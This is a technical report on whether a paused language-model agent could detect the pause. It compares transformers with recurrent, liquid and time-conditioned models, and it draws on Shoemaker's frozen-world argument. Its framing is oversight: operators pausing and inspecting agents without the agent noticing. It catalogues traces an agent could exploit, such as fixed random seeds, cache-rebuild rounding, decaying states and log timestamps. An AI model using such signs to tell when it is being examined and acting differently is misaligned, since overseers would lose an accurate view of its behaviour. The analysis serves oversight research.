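# Can a language-model agent tell that it was paused mid-task? Transformers compared with recurrent and continually learning agents

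## How a language-model agent runs and what a pause is

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. A language-model agent is such a model plus an ordinary program that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as running a command or editing a file. An operator can pause an agent partway through a task and resume it later. Whether the pause leaves a trace the agent could detect depends on how the model generates text and on what the surrounding computers store while the model is not running.

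The question matters because people who oversee agents may want to pause one, examine it and let it continue without the pause changing what it does next. If the agent could tell that someone had paused it, its behaviour afterwards would no longer be a reliable guide to how it behaves when left alone.

### From text to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a single character. In Willison's *How coding agents work*, for example, the phrase "the cat sat on the " becomes six integers, starting with 3086 and 9059. A model's context is all the tokens it can read at a given step.

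The model processes the context using its weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. For example, the word "there" gets a very high probability after "Once upon a time" (Shanahan and Singler, 2024, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*). The software then samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the context and starts the next forward pass. The draw relies on a random-number generator, a small routine whose current internal numbers determine all its later draws.

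Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, set out what happens inside one. The network turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, multiplication by weight matrices yields three new vectors, the query q, the key k and the value v. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, and takes a weighted average of their values:

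y = V · softmax(Kᵀq / √d)

K and V hold the keys and values side by side, d is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result goes through a small network and then to the next layer. After the last layer, one more transformation gives the probabilities for the next token.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so servers store them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache. It takes up a lot of memory: *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The work on a request accordingly falls into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens that are already known at once and fills the cache. In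 decode, it generates new tokens one by one and adds to the cache as it goes. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a step of this process as a function:

(y, ΔC) = F_θ(x, C)

Here θ is the weights, x the current token, C the existing cache, y the next token and ΔC the new keys and values. The function does not take the time of day or the time since the previous step as input, and the formal argument that a halt leaves no trace starts from this fact.

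### The loop around the model

The harness is the program that turns a model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It combines the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a context, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the final message.

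Codex's requests are stateless, so each one resends the whole history rather than relying on a conversation stored on the server. The agent carries the task from one step to the next mainly as text. The server may also keep a cache, but only to avoid repeating computation.

Course slides from UT Austin divide an agent step between three layers. The model chooses the step, the harness checks it against the rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. In the slides' example, the result is a line reporting two failed tests, fourteen passed tests and a running time of 3.1 seconds, which goes into the model's context. Any information the model can use about the outside world, including durations, reaches it this way.

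Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests two files, edits one, and requests another test run. The tests pass, and the model finishes with a message to the user.

### Six hours after token 412

Suppose this agent has seen the three failures and read the files, and the model is now generating a long answer that contains the edit. The context held 20,000 tokens before the answer began. The server halts after the 412th token of the answer and continues with the 413th six hours later. Nobody adds anything to the context in between.

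In this report, a pause is a halt after which the same task continues, with no new text unless stated otherwise. If an agent halts for six hours after token 412, those hours pass in wall-clock time, but in step time, which counts tokens or updates, token 413 immediately follows token 412.

Several things exist during those six hours.

- The weights. The server may move them out of the processor's memory and load them again, but they are the same numbers.
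- The tokens, 20,412 integers in all. They fit in a small file.
- The state of the random-number generator, if the software saves it. Docs.rs' *llama-cpp-4 0.3.1*, the documentation of a programming interface to the llama.cpp software for running models, lists it next to the cache among the contents of a saved state. A server that does not save it has to start the generator from a new seed.
- Perhaps the KV cache. It covers the first 20,411 tokens, because the keys and values of the latest token come into being only in the next forward pass. At the rate for Llama-3.1-405B that is about 10 gigabytes.

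It is uncertain how long a server would keep 10 gigabytes for a halted answer. The published figures are for caches that providers keep between requests, not in the middle of an answer, but they indicate the scale. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes by default, with an option of one hour. OpenAI's minimum for its recent models is 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher price, though OpenAI adds that the minimum determines what the customer pays and does not guarantee that the stored values are reused. Six hours is longer than all of these except the 12-hour minimum. If the cache is gone, the server has to rebuild it by processing the 20,412 tokens again, which is called re-prefill. If every part of the saved state is instead restored bit for bit, the continuation is called an exact resume.

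The model does no computation during a halt. Shanahan and Singler describe it as dormant during a pause in the middle of its turn, since nothing runs between generating one token and the next. Their description covers commercial systems of early 2024, and they note that later releases have loosened some of the limits they list. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, adds that a server can suspend generation indefinitely between two tokens without affecting the eventual output. He contrasts this with animals, whose brains nobody can suspend. If someone could suspend the brain of a cook who was boiling a pan, the pan would boil over in the meantime. His claim about the output assumes that the model's state is restored unchanged, which may not happen if the cache is lost or a new seed is used.

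The agent's environment keeps changing while the model is halted. During a six-hour pause, a colleague may edit `auth.ts`, a login may expire, and the clock on the machine running the harness keeps advancing.

Other designs require the operator to save additional kinds of state at a halt. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary of the past, called its recurrent state, which it rewrites at each step instead of keeping a cache that grows with the text. An agent with online learning changes its weights as it acts, using the data it meets. The operator must also save that agent's weights as they stood at token 412, whereas the agent in the example can reload its weights from the file that the developer shipped.

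### Four kinds of halt

The pause in the example falls between two forward passes. Servers can pause this way for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes how a server that handles many requests at once may have to preempt some of them to free cache memory. The harness receives the next token late, but the model's next input is still token 412, as it would have been without the pause. Shanahan points out that a computer could in principle even stop halfway through computing a single token. That kind of pause belongs with this case because it also leaves the text unchanged.

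A halt between turns or tool calls happens in the harness instead. The model has finished a piece of output, such as a request to run the tests, and the harness waits before acting on it. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets developers add hooks here, which are bits of code that intercept a tool call before it runs, or require a person's approval. The agent then waits until that person answers. Unlike the halt after token 412, this one comes when the model is due to receive new text anyway, either a tool result or a user message, and that text may contain signs of the delay. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool result, so the outcome of the check is in its context.

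An engineer could also use the halt to read the agent's internal state, either by copying the cache or by rerunning the last forward pass on another machine and recording the intermediate numbers. If the engineer works only on the copy, the original is unchanged, and the agent can continue from the same state as after a plain halt. Questions put to the agent in the ongoing conversation, however, become part of its context and so change that state.

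Someone can also change the state before the task continues. The simplest way is to edit the text. As Shanahan remarks, a conversation with a language model can be edited, copied and merged, and even a different model can continue the result. An engineer can also alter numbers in the cache or the weights. Some changes are routine. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. Any such change would affect the agent's later behaviour in the same way even if it took only a millisecond. An experiment in which a model notices an altered state therefore gives little evidence about whether it can notice a pause.

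### Trace and detection

A trace is any difference in the agent's state or later inputs that the pause caused. The agent detects the pause only if its later computation or output reliably distinguishes paused runs from unpaused ones. Detection requires a trace, but a pause can leave a trace that the agent has no means of detecting.

If the server did not save the random-number generator's state and restarts the generator from a new seed after six hours, the draws from token 413 on will differ from those that would have come without the pause. The agent may even write a different fix for the tests. But the new draws follow the same probabilities, so as long as the generator is good, any answer that can follow a pause is just as likely in a run without one. The finished code therefore contains no evidence of the pause, for a human reviewer or for the model.

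It is less clear whether a model could detect the loss of its cache. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, argues that sending the tokens again restores the text but not the exact working state that the model had built from it. He gives no measurements and allows that his account may miss some subtleties, but small differences can be expected because computers round, and prefill may add the same numbers in a different order than decode did. For example, the probability of a token at position 413 might come out as 0.9312 instead of 0.9311 (invented figures). An engineer who had kept the old cache could find this trace by comparing the two caches. The model has only the rebuilt cache, so it could detect the change only if some part of its later computation responded to the shift as a mark of rebuilding. Logic alone rules out detecting the new seed, but it does not rule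 this out, because rounding differences might follow a pattern. Measurements are needed to find out whether they do and whether any model responds to it.

### Sensing and inferring

Suppose the agent finishes its answer after the pause and the harness runs the tests again. The first test log was stamped 09:14, and the new one is stamped 15:20. The model may well write that about six hours have passed. If so, it has inferred the gap from evidence in its context, much as a patient waking from an anaesthetic can use the clock on the wall to work out how long the operation took. Sensing the pause would mean responding to it through the agent's internal state, without any such evidence.

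Timestamps are common enough in prompts that Anthropic uses one to illustrate a frequent caching mistake. If a developer puts a time that changes with every request at the end of the text to be cached, the stored copy can't be reused. Timestamps are also weak evidence of a pause, since the gap between 09:14 and 15:20 could mean either that the model was halted or that a test run took six hours.

An experimenter can tell inference from sensing by changing the text and the pause separately. If the harness changes the second timestamp to 09:15, the model no longer infers a pause, even though the pause was just as long. If the harness puts 15:20 into a run that never stopped, the model will wrongly infer a pause. An agent that sensed pauses would respond differently to paused and unpaused runs even when the two contexts were identical, token for token.

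## The argument that a halt leaves no trace in a transformer

If the server restores everything exactly after the halt at token 412, then token 413 and everything after it do not depend on whether the halt lasted six hours or a millisecond, because the length of the halt is not used in the calculation. It is harder to say what the server must restore for the restoration to be exact, and whether a transformer has any state to restore.

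### The proof

Let W be the weights, x₁, …, xₜ the tokens up to the halt, and Cₜ the cache for those tokens. Let D be the length of the pause in seconds, with D = 0 if the run has no pause.

The cache depends only on the weights and the tokens:

Cₜ = g(W, x₁, …, xₜ)

The cache starts empty. The forward pass on the first token uses only W and x₁, so the keys and values it adds depend only on these. Each later pass takes W, one new token and the existing cache, and appends new keys and values. So if the cache up to token t − 1 depends only on the weights and the tokens, the cache up to token t does too, and by induction this holds for a text of any length. The same pass also gives the probabilities for the next token, so both the cache and these probabilities are functions of W and x₁, …, xₜ, and neither depends on D.

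Now let S be the complete saved state: the weights, the tokens, the cache and, if the software saves it, the state of the random-number generator. As long as the random draw does not depend on D, the next token has the same distribution for every length of pause:

P(xₜ₊₁ | S, D) = P(xₜ₊₁ | S)

The pass after that starts from S and xₜ₊₁, and again D plays no part in it. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole continuation F:

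P(F | S, D) = P(F | S)

The equation still holds if tool results arrive along the way, as long as they don't depend on D either. F can include every intermediate number the network computes after the halt, so the result also covers internal changes that don't show up in what the model writes.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Between the pause and the future, given the state, it is

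I(D; F | S) = average of log [ P(F | S, D) / P(F | S) ]

The fraction always equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is zero. If an experimenter pauses a random half of all runs and gives the transcripts to a judge, the judge will identify the paused runs no better than chance, whether the judge is a person, a statistical test or the model itself.

The qualifier "given the state" is needed because the text in the state can itself suggest that a pause is likely. For example, an operator might pause the agent whenever it asks to delete a file, and mention this rule in the agent's instructions. After writing such a request, the model could conclude that a pause is likely. It would conclude the same if the operator forgot to pause it, because the guess depends only on text that was there before any halt.

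*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* puts the same point compactly by describing GPT as a time-homogeneous Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Here each state is a string of tokens, which for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, can be specified with 9,628 digits. "Time-homogeneous" means that the same rule applies at every step, and the definition measures time in steps, not seconds.

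### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The weights are the same before and after the halt.
- The server restores the tokens, the cache and any other saved state bit for bit, and continues with the same arithmetic.
- No clock reading, and nothing computed from one, enters the model's input.
- The files, logins and other programs that the agent deals with are as they would have been without the halt.
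- The random draws after the halt do not depend on whether the server halted or for how long.

A six-hour pause will often break the fourth assumption, for instance because a colleague edits `auth.ts` in the meantime. But the model receives no outside text until it finishes the answer it was writing at token 412, so neither a clock nor a changed file can affect the rest of that answer. Until then, the proof uses only the assumptions about weights, restoration and random draws. The restoration assumption can fail when a server rounds differently on resuming or keeps only an approximate copy of the cache.

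A restart from a new seed can change what the agent writes without breaking the assumption about random draws. Suppose the model gives "return" a probability of 0.6, "raise" 0.3 and "pass" 0.1 at position 413 (invented figures). The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "return" if it is below 0.6, "raise" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "pass" otherwise. Without the halt, the software would have drawn 0.41 and picked "return". After the halt, it starts from a new seed, draws 0.83 and picks "raise", and the rest of the fix may be quite different.

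The model's next input is the token "raise". It does not receive the number 0.83 or the token "return" that would otherwise have come. Because "raise" had a probability of 0.3 with or without a pause, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a pause by 0.3/0.3, which is 1, and leaves them unchanged. Only someone who could replay the run with the old generator would find out that the token had changed.

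The assumption fails if the software starts every generator from the same fixed seed, as some carelessly written software might. The draws after the halt would then repeat those from the beginning of the answer, which can be roughly inferred from the tokens there. The text of paused runs would therefore contain a pattern that unpaused runs lack. To use it, a model would have to infer the draws from its own tokens and notice that they repeat.

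### Whether a transformer has a state

If language models were entirely stateless, as people often describe them, a pause would have nothing to disturb. The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan defends a version of the stateless view in *Where is it like to be a language model?* (2026). He identifies the model with the single forward pass and treats the loop that strings the passes together as ordinary code outside it. A forward pass, he writes, "has no way of sensing whether it is inside a loop or not". He places the KV cache outside the model too, on the grounds that a model without one gives exactly the same response, only more slowly.

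Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this by having six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with a cache and again without one, reprocessing the entire text for every token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and generation without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This is good evidence that the cache is not a separate store of information, but a weak test of whether rebuilding it is exact. The models always took the most probable token, so the test would have missed a small shift in the probabilities unless it changed which token was most probable.

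Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes up through the layers, and each layer adds its result to it. Keys and values are fixed transformations of that vector. Qasim and colleagues also recomputed the keys and values from it, and the results exactly matched the cached numbers in every layer with full attention. However, their proof holds only if the operations run in the same order both times, and a server that rebuilds thousands of tokens in one batch may not keep to that order.

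One of the six models, Gemma 3 4B, was an exception in a further test. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. Recomputing keys and values in those layers without the window's rules for position and masking lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would achieve. Those layers still compute their cache from weights and tokens, so the result is consistent with the formula for Cₜ, but a server has to follow the model's own rules when it rebuilds a cache.

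The opposite view is that the cache is a state in the full sense. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, compared the transformer with the recurrent neural network (RNN), the older design that carries a summary h from step to step. A layer of an RNN computes

(output, hₜ) = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

and they showed that a transformer layer has the same form:

(output, (Kₜ, Vₜ)) = f(xₜ, (Kₜ₋₁, Vₜ₋₁))

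The difference is that h has a fixed size, while K and V gain a row with every token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the latent state through which the past affects later predictions. Sloan rejects the comparison with an RNN's hidden state. But Oren and colleagues note in a footnote that their argument also applies to software that does not cache. So by "state" they mean the keys and values that a step needs, whether the server reads them from memory or recomputes them. Sloan's proof that the cache is dispensable does not refute that claim.

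The two sides agree on the equations but answer different questions, which the word "stateless" blurs together. Suppose that while the agent reads `auth.ts`, a middle layer produces a vector that represents a reversed comparison in the login code. The next layer computes its keys and values from that vector, and they make the result available at token 413, even if none of the answer's first 412 tokens mentions the comparison. Each new token can therefore draw on earlier computation as well as the text. But W and the tokens fully determine the vector, so if the server discarded it and processed the file again, it would get the same vector, apart from rounding.

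Commercial services routinely use prompt caching, which *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) defines as reusing the keys and values of a matching prompt across requests. A request can therefore begin with keys and values that the server computed some time ago for a different request. This would give wrong results if the keys and values depended on when the server computed them.

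### Restoring the state and rebuilding it

The proof uses only two premises, that S is complete and that the server restores it exactly, so it holds whoever is right about the word "state". It therefore applies to any program whose next state depends only on its current state, its inputs and some random noise. Examples include a recurrent network and a chess program that someone closes mid-game and reopens the next day.

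A transformer differs from an RNN in what happens when the saved state is lost. In Gemma 3 4B the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token, by Qasim and colleagues' count, yet the server can recreate all of it from the text of the conversation, which it already has as a list of integers of a few bytes each. An RNN's summary is also computed from its inputs, and a server could in principle rebuild it by replaying them all in order, but the summary is meant to make keeping the inputs unnecessary. Sloan asks where a provider would store the states of all its users' conversations if it ran an RNN on the scale of Google's Gemini, and whether it would have to keep them on disk forever.

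Some transformers lose this advantage too, because a server can delete parts of the cache to save memory. Oren and colleagues propose a rule that, whenever the cache is full, drops the token receiving the least attention at that step. On some tasks, a cache one-eighth the normal size gave nearly the same results as a full-size one. But the remaining entries still depend on the deleted ones, because the network computed them while the deleted tokens were present. If a server loses such a cache and processes the whole text again, it ends up with a different state unless it repeats the deletions in the same order. An exact copy of the reduced cache does restore the old state, so the proof still holds.

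Qasim and colleagues tried five deletion schemes, including this one, on two small models, and only 5% to 28% of the generated tokens matched those from the full cache. If the server switched between a reduced and a full cache during a pause, the agent's text could therefore change considerably. That change would be a trace of the pause, though the model would still need some way to recognise it as one.

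### Prefill, decode and swapped contexts

If the cache is gone after six hours, the server has to run a re-prefill, which processes together the 412 tokens that the model had generated one by one. As posters on internet forums have argued, the model cannot detect the pause from this extra step, at least in exact arithmetic, because every component of a transformer computes the same result in prefill as in decode.

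Consider a single layer at token 300 of the answer. Its attention block receives the vector for token 300 from the layer below and uses its own layer's keys and values for all tokens up to and including token 300. The small network that follows receives only the vector for token 300. In decode, these are the only inputs because the later tokens do not exist yet. In prefill, the later tokens exist, but a mask stops attention from reaching them. The layer therefore has the same inputs in both phases and produces the same outputs, which become the inputs of the next layer. Repeating this from the bottom layer to the top gives the same cache in both cases. No input indicates which phase the network is in.

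The forum version of the argument came up in a discussion about whether models could have experiences. It also claims that prefill and decode would feel the same, which depends on what experience is. The step about inputs is enough to answer the question of pauses, and it doesn't depend on any view of experience.

A model can tell to some extent who wrote a passage, because markers in the context separate the user's turns from its own. But those markers are part of the text, which is the same in prefill and decode. The argument does not account for rounding, which can differ between the two phases because servers often run different code for them.

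Another informal argument is that a model given one context for one forward pass and a completely different context for the next would not detect the change, whereas a person would certainly notice if their surroundings changed in an instant. This is correct if the server replaces the cache along with the tokens. The second pass then computes its result from the second context, and nothing from the first is left for comparison.

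Qasim and colleagues carried out something close to this swap. They ran one of their models on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual vectors partway up the network with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra", with probabilities identical to those from an ordinary run on the Australian question, whichever of the 30 layers they chose for the replacement. They describe the output as depending only on the current vectors, "independent of how that state was produced". The equations all but guarantee this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements them correctly.

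In a conversation, each context contains nearly everything from the previous one, so some people object to describing a model as a series of unrelated moments. The objection is fair, but the overlap doesn't help the model detect a pause. The state is exactly the same before and after a pause, which is more overlap than normal operation requires. The swap argument may not hold if someone replaces only part of the state, such as the tokens but not the cache, because any resulting mismatch could affect the model's later output.

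### Shoemaker's frozen regions

The idea of a halt that nobody inside it can notice is older than language models. Shoemaker (1969), in *Time Without Change*, used such a halt to argue that time could pass without anything changing, which Aristotle and Hume had denied. Aristotle cited the legendary sleepers of Sardinia, who on waking join the earlier "now" to the later one and leave out the time between. Similarly, if a transformer is halted after token 412, token 413 still follows directly for the model.

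Shoemaker imagines a world with three regions, A, B and C. From time to time one of them freezes for a year, and everything in it stops, including growth and decay. People in the other regions can see the freeze but cannot enter the frozen region. When the freeze ends, eggs that were fresh when it began are still fresh, and a glass of beer still has its foam. A man who was halfway through a sentence finishes it, and neither he nor his listeners notice any interruption.

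People in a frozen region can still find out about the freeze. Anyone who was looking into another region when the freeze began will seem to see saplings turn into grown trees in an instant. They may at first refuse to believe that a year has passed, but Shoemaker thinks that their neighbours' reports and the sight of other regions freezing would eventually persuade them.

The inhabitants then keep records and find that A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. So A and B freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth, and each time the people in the remaining region can confirm it. All three should freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody could observe that freeze, but Shoemaker argues that the inhabitants would have good grounds for believing that it happened.

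He considers the reply that the records fit another theory equally well, in which the regions skip the freeze whenever all three would freeze at once. He answers that the first theory is simpler. To strengthen the case, he adds that freezes vary in length and that people feel sluggish beforehand, for longer when the coming freeze is longer. If the sluggishness before the sixtieth year indicated a long freeze but the inhabitants observed only a short one, or none, the theory of skipped freezes would need more and more special exceptions.

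A paused agent is like a region that freezes alone. The server, the harness and the rest of the world keep going, so someone can always measure the halt from outside. The agent's case also avoids the most serious difficulty in Shoemaker's argument, which is explaining how a total freeze could end. If nothing changes for a year, the world is in the same state at the end of the year as at the beginning, and it is hard to see why that state would start change again then and not earlier. Shoemaker has to allow that having been in one state for a whole year could itself be a cause. The agent's restart needs no such cause, because a scheduler on the server starts the next forward pass.

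The sluggishness in Shoemaker's example corresponds to a message in the context announcing maintenance at noon. The message would give the model a reason to expect a halt, but like the operator's rule about deleted files, it would be part of S before the halt began. The saplings correspond to evidence that arrives after the halt, such as a test log with a later timestamp. Shoemaker's people can look into the next region themselves, while a model depends on the harness to put the log into its context.

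Shoemaker ends by considering freezes that nobody could ever detect. He does not think the idea is contradictory, but he holds that believing in them could never be reasonable, because they could not be part of the simplest explanation of what people observe. The model's case is less extreme because the operator can record each halt, and the model's training data may include text about how servers schedule their work. A model could therefore have good reason to believe that servers sometimes halt it mid-answer, but still be unable to tell whether a halt came after token 412.

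## Recurrent models: counted steps and continuous time

It is easy to suppose that a recurrent agent would notice a pause even if a transformer would not. Its running state is somewhat like that of a brain, and a brain's state keeps changing when nothing new comes in. The state of a standard recurrent network, however, changes only when the network receives an input:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the state after t tokens and xₜ₊₁ is the next token. The length of a pause does not appear in the equation, so the proof for the transformer also applies to this network, with hₜ in place of the cache. Oren and colleagues describe a transformer as a recurrent network with a growing state. The proof still holds under that description, because neither form of the equations has a variable for clock time.

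Recurrent networks do lose old information, but they lose it by the step. A common design is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose update Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, write as

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The network uses the latest input and the old state to compute zₜ, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and h̃ₜ, the proposed new content. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If zₜ were 0.1 at every step, 35% of an old value would remain after ten tokens (0.9¹⁰). Six hours without a token would not change the value.

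### State carried between tokens

Many recent language models are hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes models for agents that mix attention with Mamba layers. Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network derived from equations for continuous-time systems. The network computes the step size in these equations, Δ, from the current token rather than from elapsed time, and Δ determines how strongly that token changes the state. A halt between two tokens therefore has no effect on Δ.

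A transformer can also carry extra state from token to token. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, added such a state to a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Each of its 62 layers keeps one vector C from the previous token and mixes it into the current one:

h̃ₜ = (1 − α) ⊙ hₜ + α ⊙ norm(Cₜ₋₁)

Cₜ = h̃ₜ + FFN(norm(h̃ₜ))

In these equations, hₜ is the layer's vector after attention, norm rescales a vector, and FFN is the small network that follows attention. After training, the entries of α are between 0.024 and 0.035, so about 3% of the mixture comes from the previous token's state. The 62 vectors take up 651 kilobytes however long the text is. A server that pauses this model has to save them along with the KV cache, but again the equations don't depend on how long it keeps them.

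The model can also run up to four forward passes on one token before producing the next, and every pass updates C, so a careless restart is riskier than with an ordinary transformer. If a server repeats an ordinary transformer's last forward pass, it gets the same numbers, apart from rounding, but in Aviss's model the repeated pass changes the state. She compared one pass with two at the first token generated for each of 198 difficult science questions, and on average only 63.5% of the 1,024 most active entries in the internal vectors stayed the same. An extra pass on resumption would therefore leave a trace, but its size would not depend on how long the pause lasted.

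An earlier version of the model, described in Aviss (2025), *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, produced output that might look like a sense of time. Aviss added the carried state to Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it. When she set the blend to 2.7%, ran one pass per token and asked the model to examine its own thinking, it wrote "wait" and then "pause" repeatedly. She suggests the model may be aware that the text is being "printed too fast" for its internal state to settle.

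The equations allow the state to reflect running "too fast" if that means too few passes per token. The state can't reflect speed in seconds, because it changes in the same way at fifty tokens a second as at one token an hour. The model's repetition of "pause" is weak evidence that it was aware even of the number of passes, since it also got stuck on other words, such as "the the the". Aviss's control runs are further evidence against any dependence on seconds. When the model always chose the most probable token, it reproduced its outputs token for token, including on the same type of processor in other data-centre zones. She was not testing pauses, but the timing between passes probably varied between these runs.

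### Networks that use elapsed time

Some recurrent networks do respond to gaps, because their designers included elapsed time in the update. Che and colleagues built one for hospital records, in which measurements arrive at irregular intervals and an old reading becomes less informative with time. Their network, GRU-D, receives δ, the time since each variable was last measured, and computes a decay factor:

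γₜ = exp(−max(0, W δₜ + b))

Training sets the decay's own parameters, W and b. Before each update, the network multiplies the old state by γ, so a long gap can shrink it. The network uses a similar factor to move its estimate of a missing measurement from the last observed value towards that variable's average. When Che and colleagues trained GRU-D to predict deaths in intensive care, most of the 33 variables ended up with an almost constant decay factor. For a few, including weight, arterial pH, temperature and respiration rate, the network relied much less on old readings.

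GRU-D takes δ from the time stamps in the record, which may differ from the server's clock. If a hospital is analysing last year's records and halts the program for six hours partway through one, the next time stamp is unchanged, so the halt has no effect on the network's state. If the network is monitoring a patient live and misses six hours of readings, the next time stamp is six hours later and the state shrinks accordingly.

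Liquid time-constant networks, which Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced, describe the state as changing continuously:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the state of a unit, τ its basic time constant, A a learned number, and f the output of a small network that depends on the input and the current state. When f = 0, x decays exponentially and falls to 37% of its value in τ seconds. A larger f speeds up the change. If τ is 30 seconds and f is 0.1 per second, the effective time constant is 7.5 seconds. The designers call the time constant "liquid" because it varies with the input.

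An ordinary computer can't run this equation continuously, so the software advances it in steps of length Δt:

x(t + Δt) = (x(t) + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

The software has to supply Δt. If it supplies the same value for every input, a liquid network is as insensitive to a halt as a GRU. Later "closed-form" versions replace the many small steps with a single calculation, but *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) still lists Δt among the inputs to that calculation. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the LFM2 family has extended liquid-inspired designs to 8.3 billion parameters. Whether such a model would respond to a pause depends on whether its software passes it intervals in seconds, which a liquid-inspired design does not guarantee. A network can also use intervals without being recurrent. *Liquid Gated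 Attention* (2026) uses the time between successive inputs to control a gate in an attention model.

Physical hardware can work without a supplied Δt. Hasani and colleagues relate their equation to a standard model of a nerve cell, dv/dt = −g v + S(t), in which the voltage v leaks away at rate g and signals S from other cells add to it. An engineer can implement this model as a circuit in which a capacitor holds the voltage and its charge leaks through a resistor. If the operator stops the inputs for a minute, the charge keeps leaking for that minute, whereas a digital simulation of the same neuron stops when its program stops.

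### A state that decays in seconds

Suppose one entry of an agent's state is 1.0 when the operator halts it, and that it decays as exp(−d/30), where d is the number of seconds since the last input. After 60 seconds the formula gives exp(−2), or 0.135. The value that the agent actually resumes with depends on what the operator does with the decay during the halt:

| During the 60-second halt | State on resumption | Trace? |
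|---|---|---|
| The decay is frozen with the rest of the agent | 1.000 | No |
| The decay keeps running, as in a leaky circuit | 0.135 | Yes |
| The decay is frozen, but the software supplies the 60-second gap on resumption | 0.135 | Yes |

To remove the trace of a pause from the leaky circuit, an operator has to measure the voltages before the halt and restore them afterwards. In a model that receives the elapsed time as an input, the operator only has to enter zero. The operator can also enter 60 seconds for an agent that never stopped, which puts it in the same state as an agent that stopped for 60 seconds.

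The result also depends on the size of the time steps the software uses. With no input, the update rule for liquid networks gives 0.333 if the program covers the minute in one step, and 0.140 if it takes sixty steps of one second. A program that normally takes short steps but covers a pause in one long step would leave a state that ordinary waiting would not produce.

Even a clear trace may not be enough for detection. A value of 0.135 could come from a state of 1.0 that decayed for 60 seconds, or from a state that was already 0.135 when the halt began, so the agent needs a second value to compare it with. Suppose another entry also started at 1.0 but has a time constant of 300 seconds. After 60 seconds it will be at 0.819, and the ratio of the first value to the second will be 0.165. If training had made the two entries equal after every input, later layers could learn to compute the gap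 from this ratio. After six hours, though, both values would be practically zero, and the agent could not tell six hours from a day.

The ratio, like a pair of timestamps, measures only the time since the last input, so an agent cannot use it to tell a halt from a slow test run.

### ChronoState: a clock for a frozen transformer

A transformer with fixed weights and no added recurrent state can become sensitive to elapsed time if someone gives it a clock. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They supplied the number of seconds since some event, τ, without writing it into the text. (This τ is a clock reading, not a time constant.) The software converts τ into 31 numbers: its logarithm, and 15 pairs of sines and cosines that vary over different timescales. It then uses them to adjust the model's internal vectors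 at 35 places:

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

Here γ and β are linear functions of the 31 numbers, and α is a learned gate that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Siavoshian and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only these parts and some small additions to the network, which together make up 0.3% of all parameters.

The test consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on both the text and the time. For example, the text might describe a stored result that is valid for an hour. The model should then reuse the result if τ is 1,800 seconds and refresh it if τ is 7,200 seconds. The model chose correctly in 93% of cases. When the experimenters set τ to zero, accuracy fell to 55%, about the same as for a model they had trained without the time channel. When they supplied the τ of a different question, accuracy fell to 33%. If this false τ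 implied a different action that was among the four choices, the model chose that action in 88% to 92% of cases.

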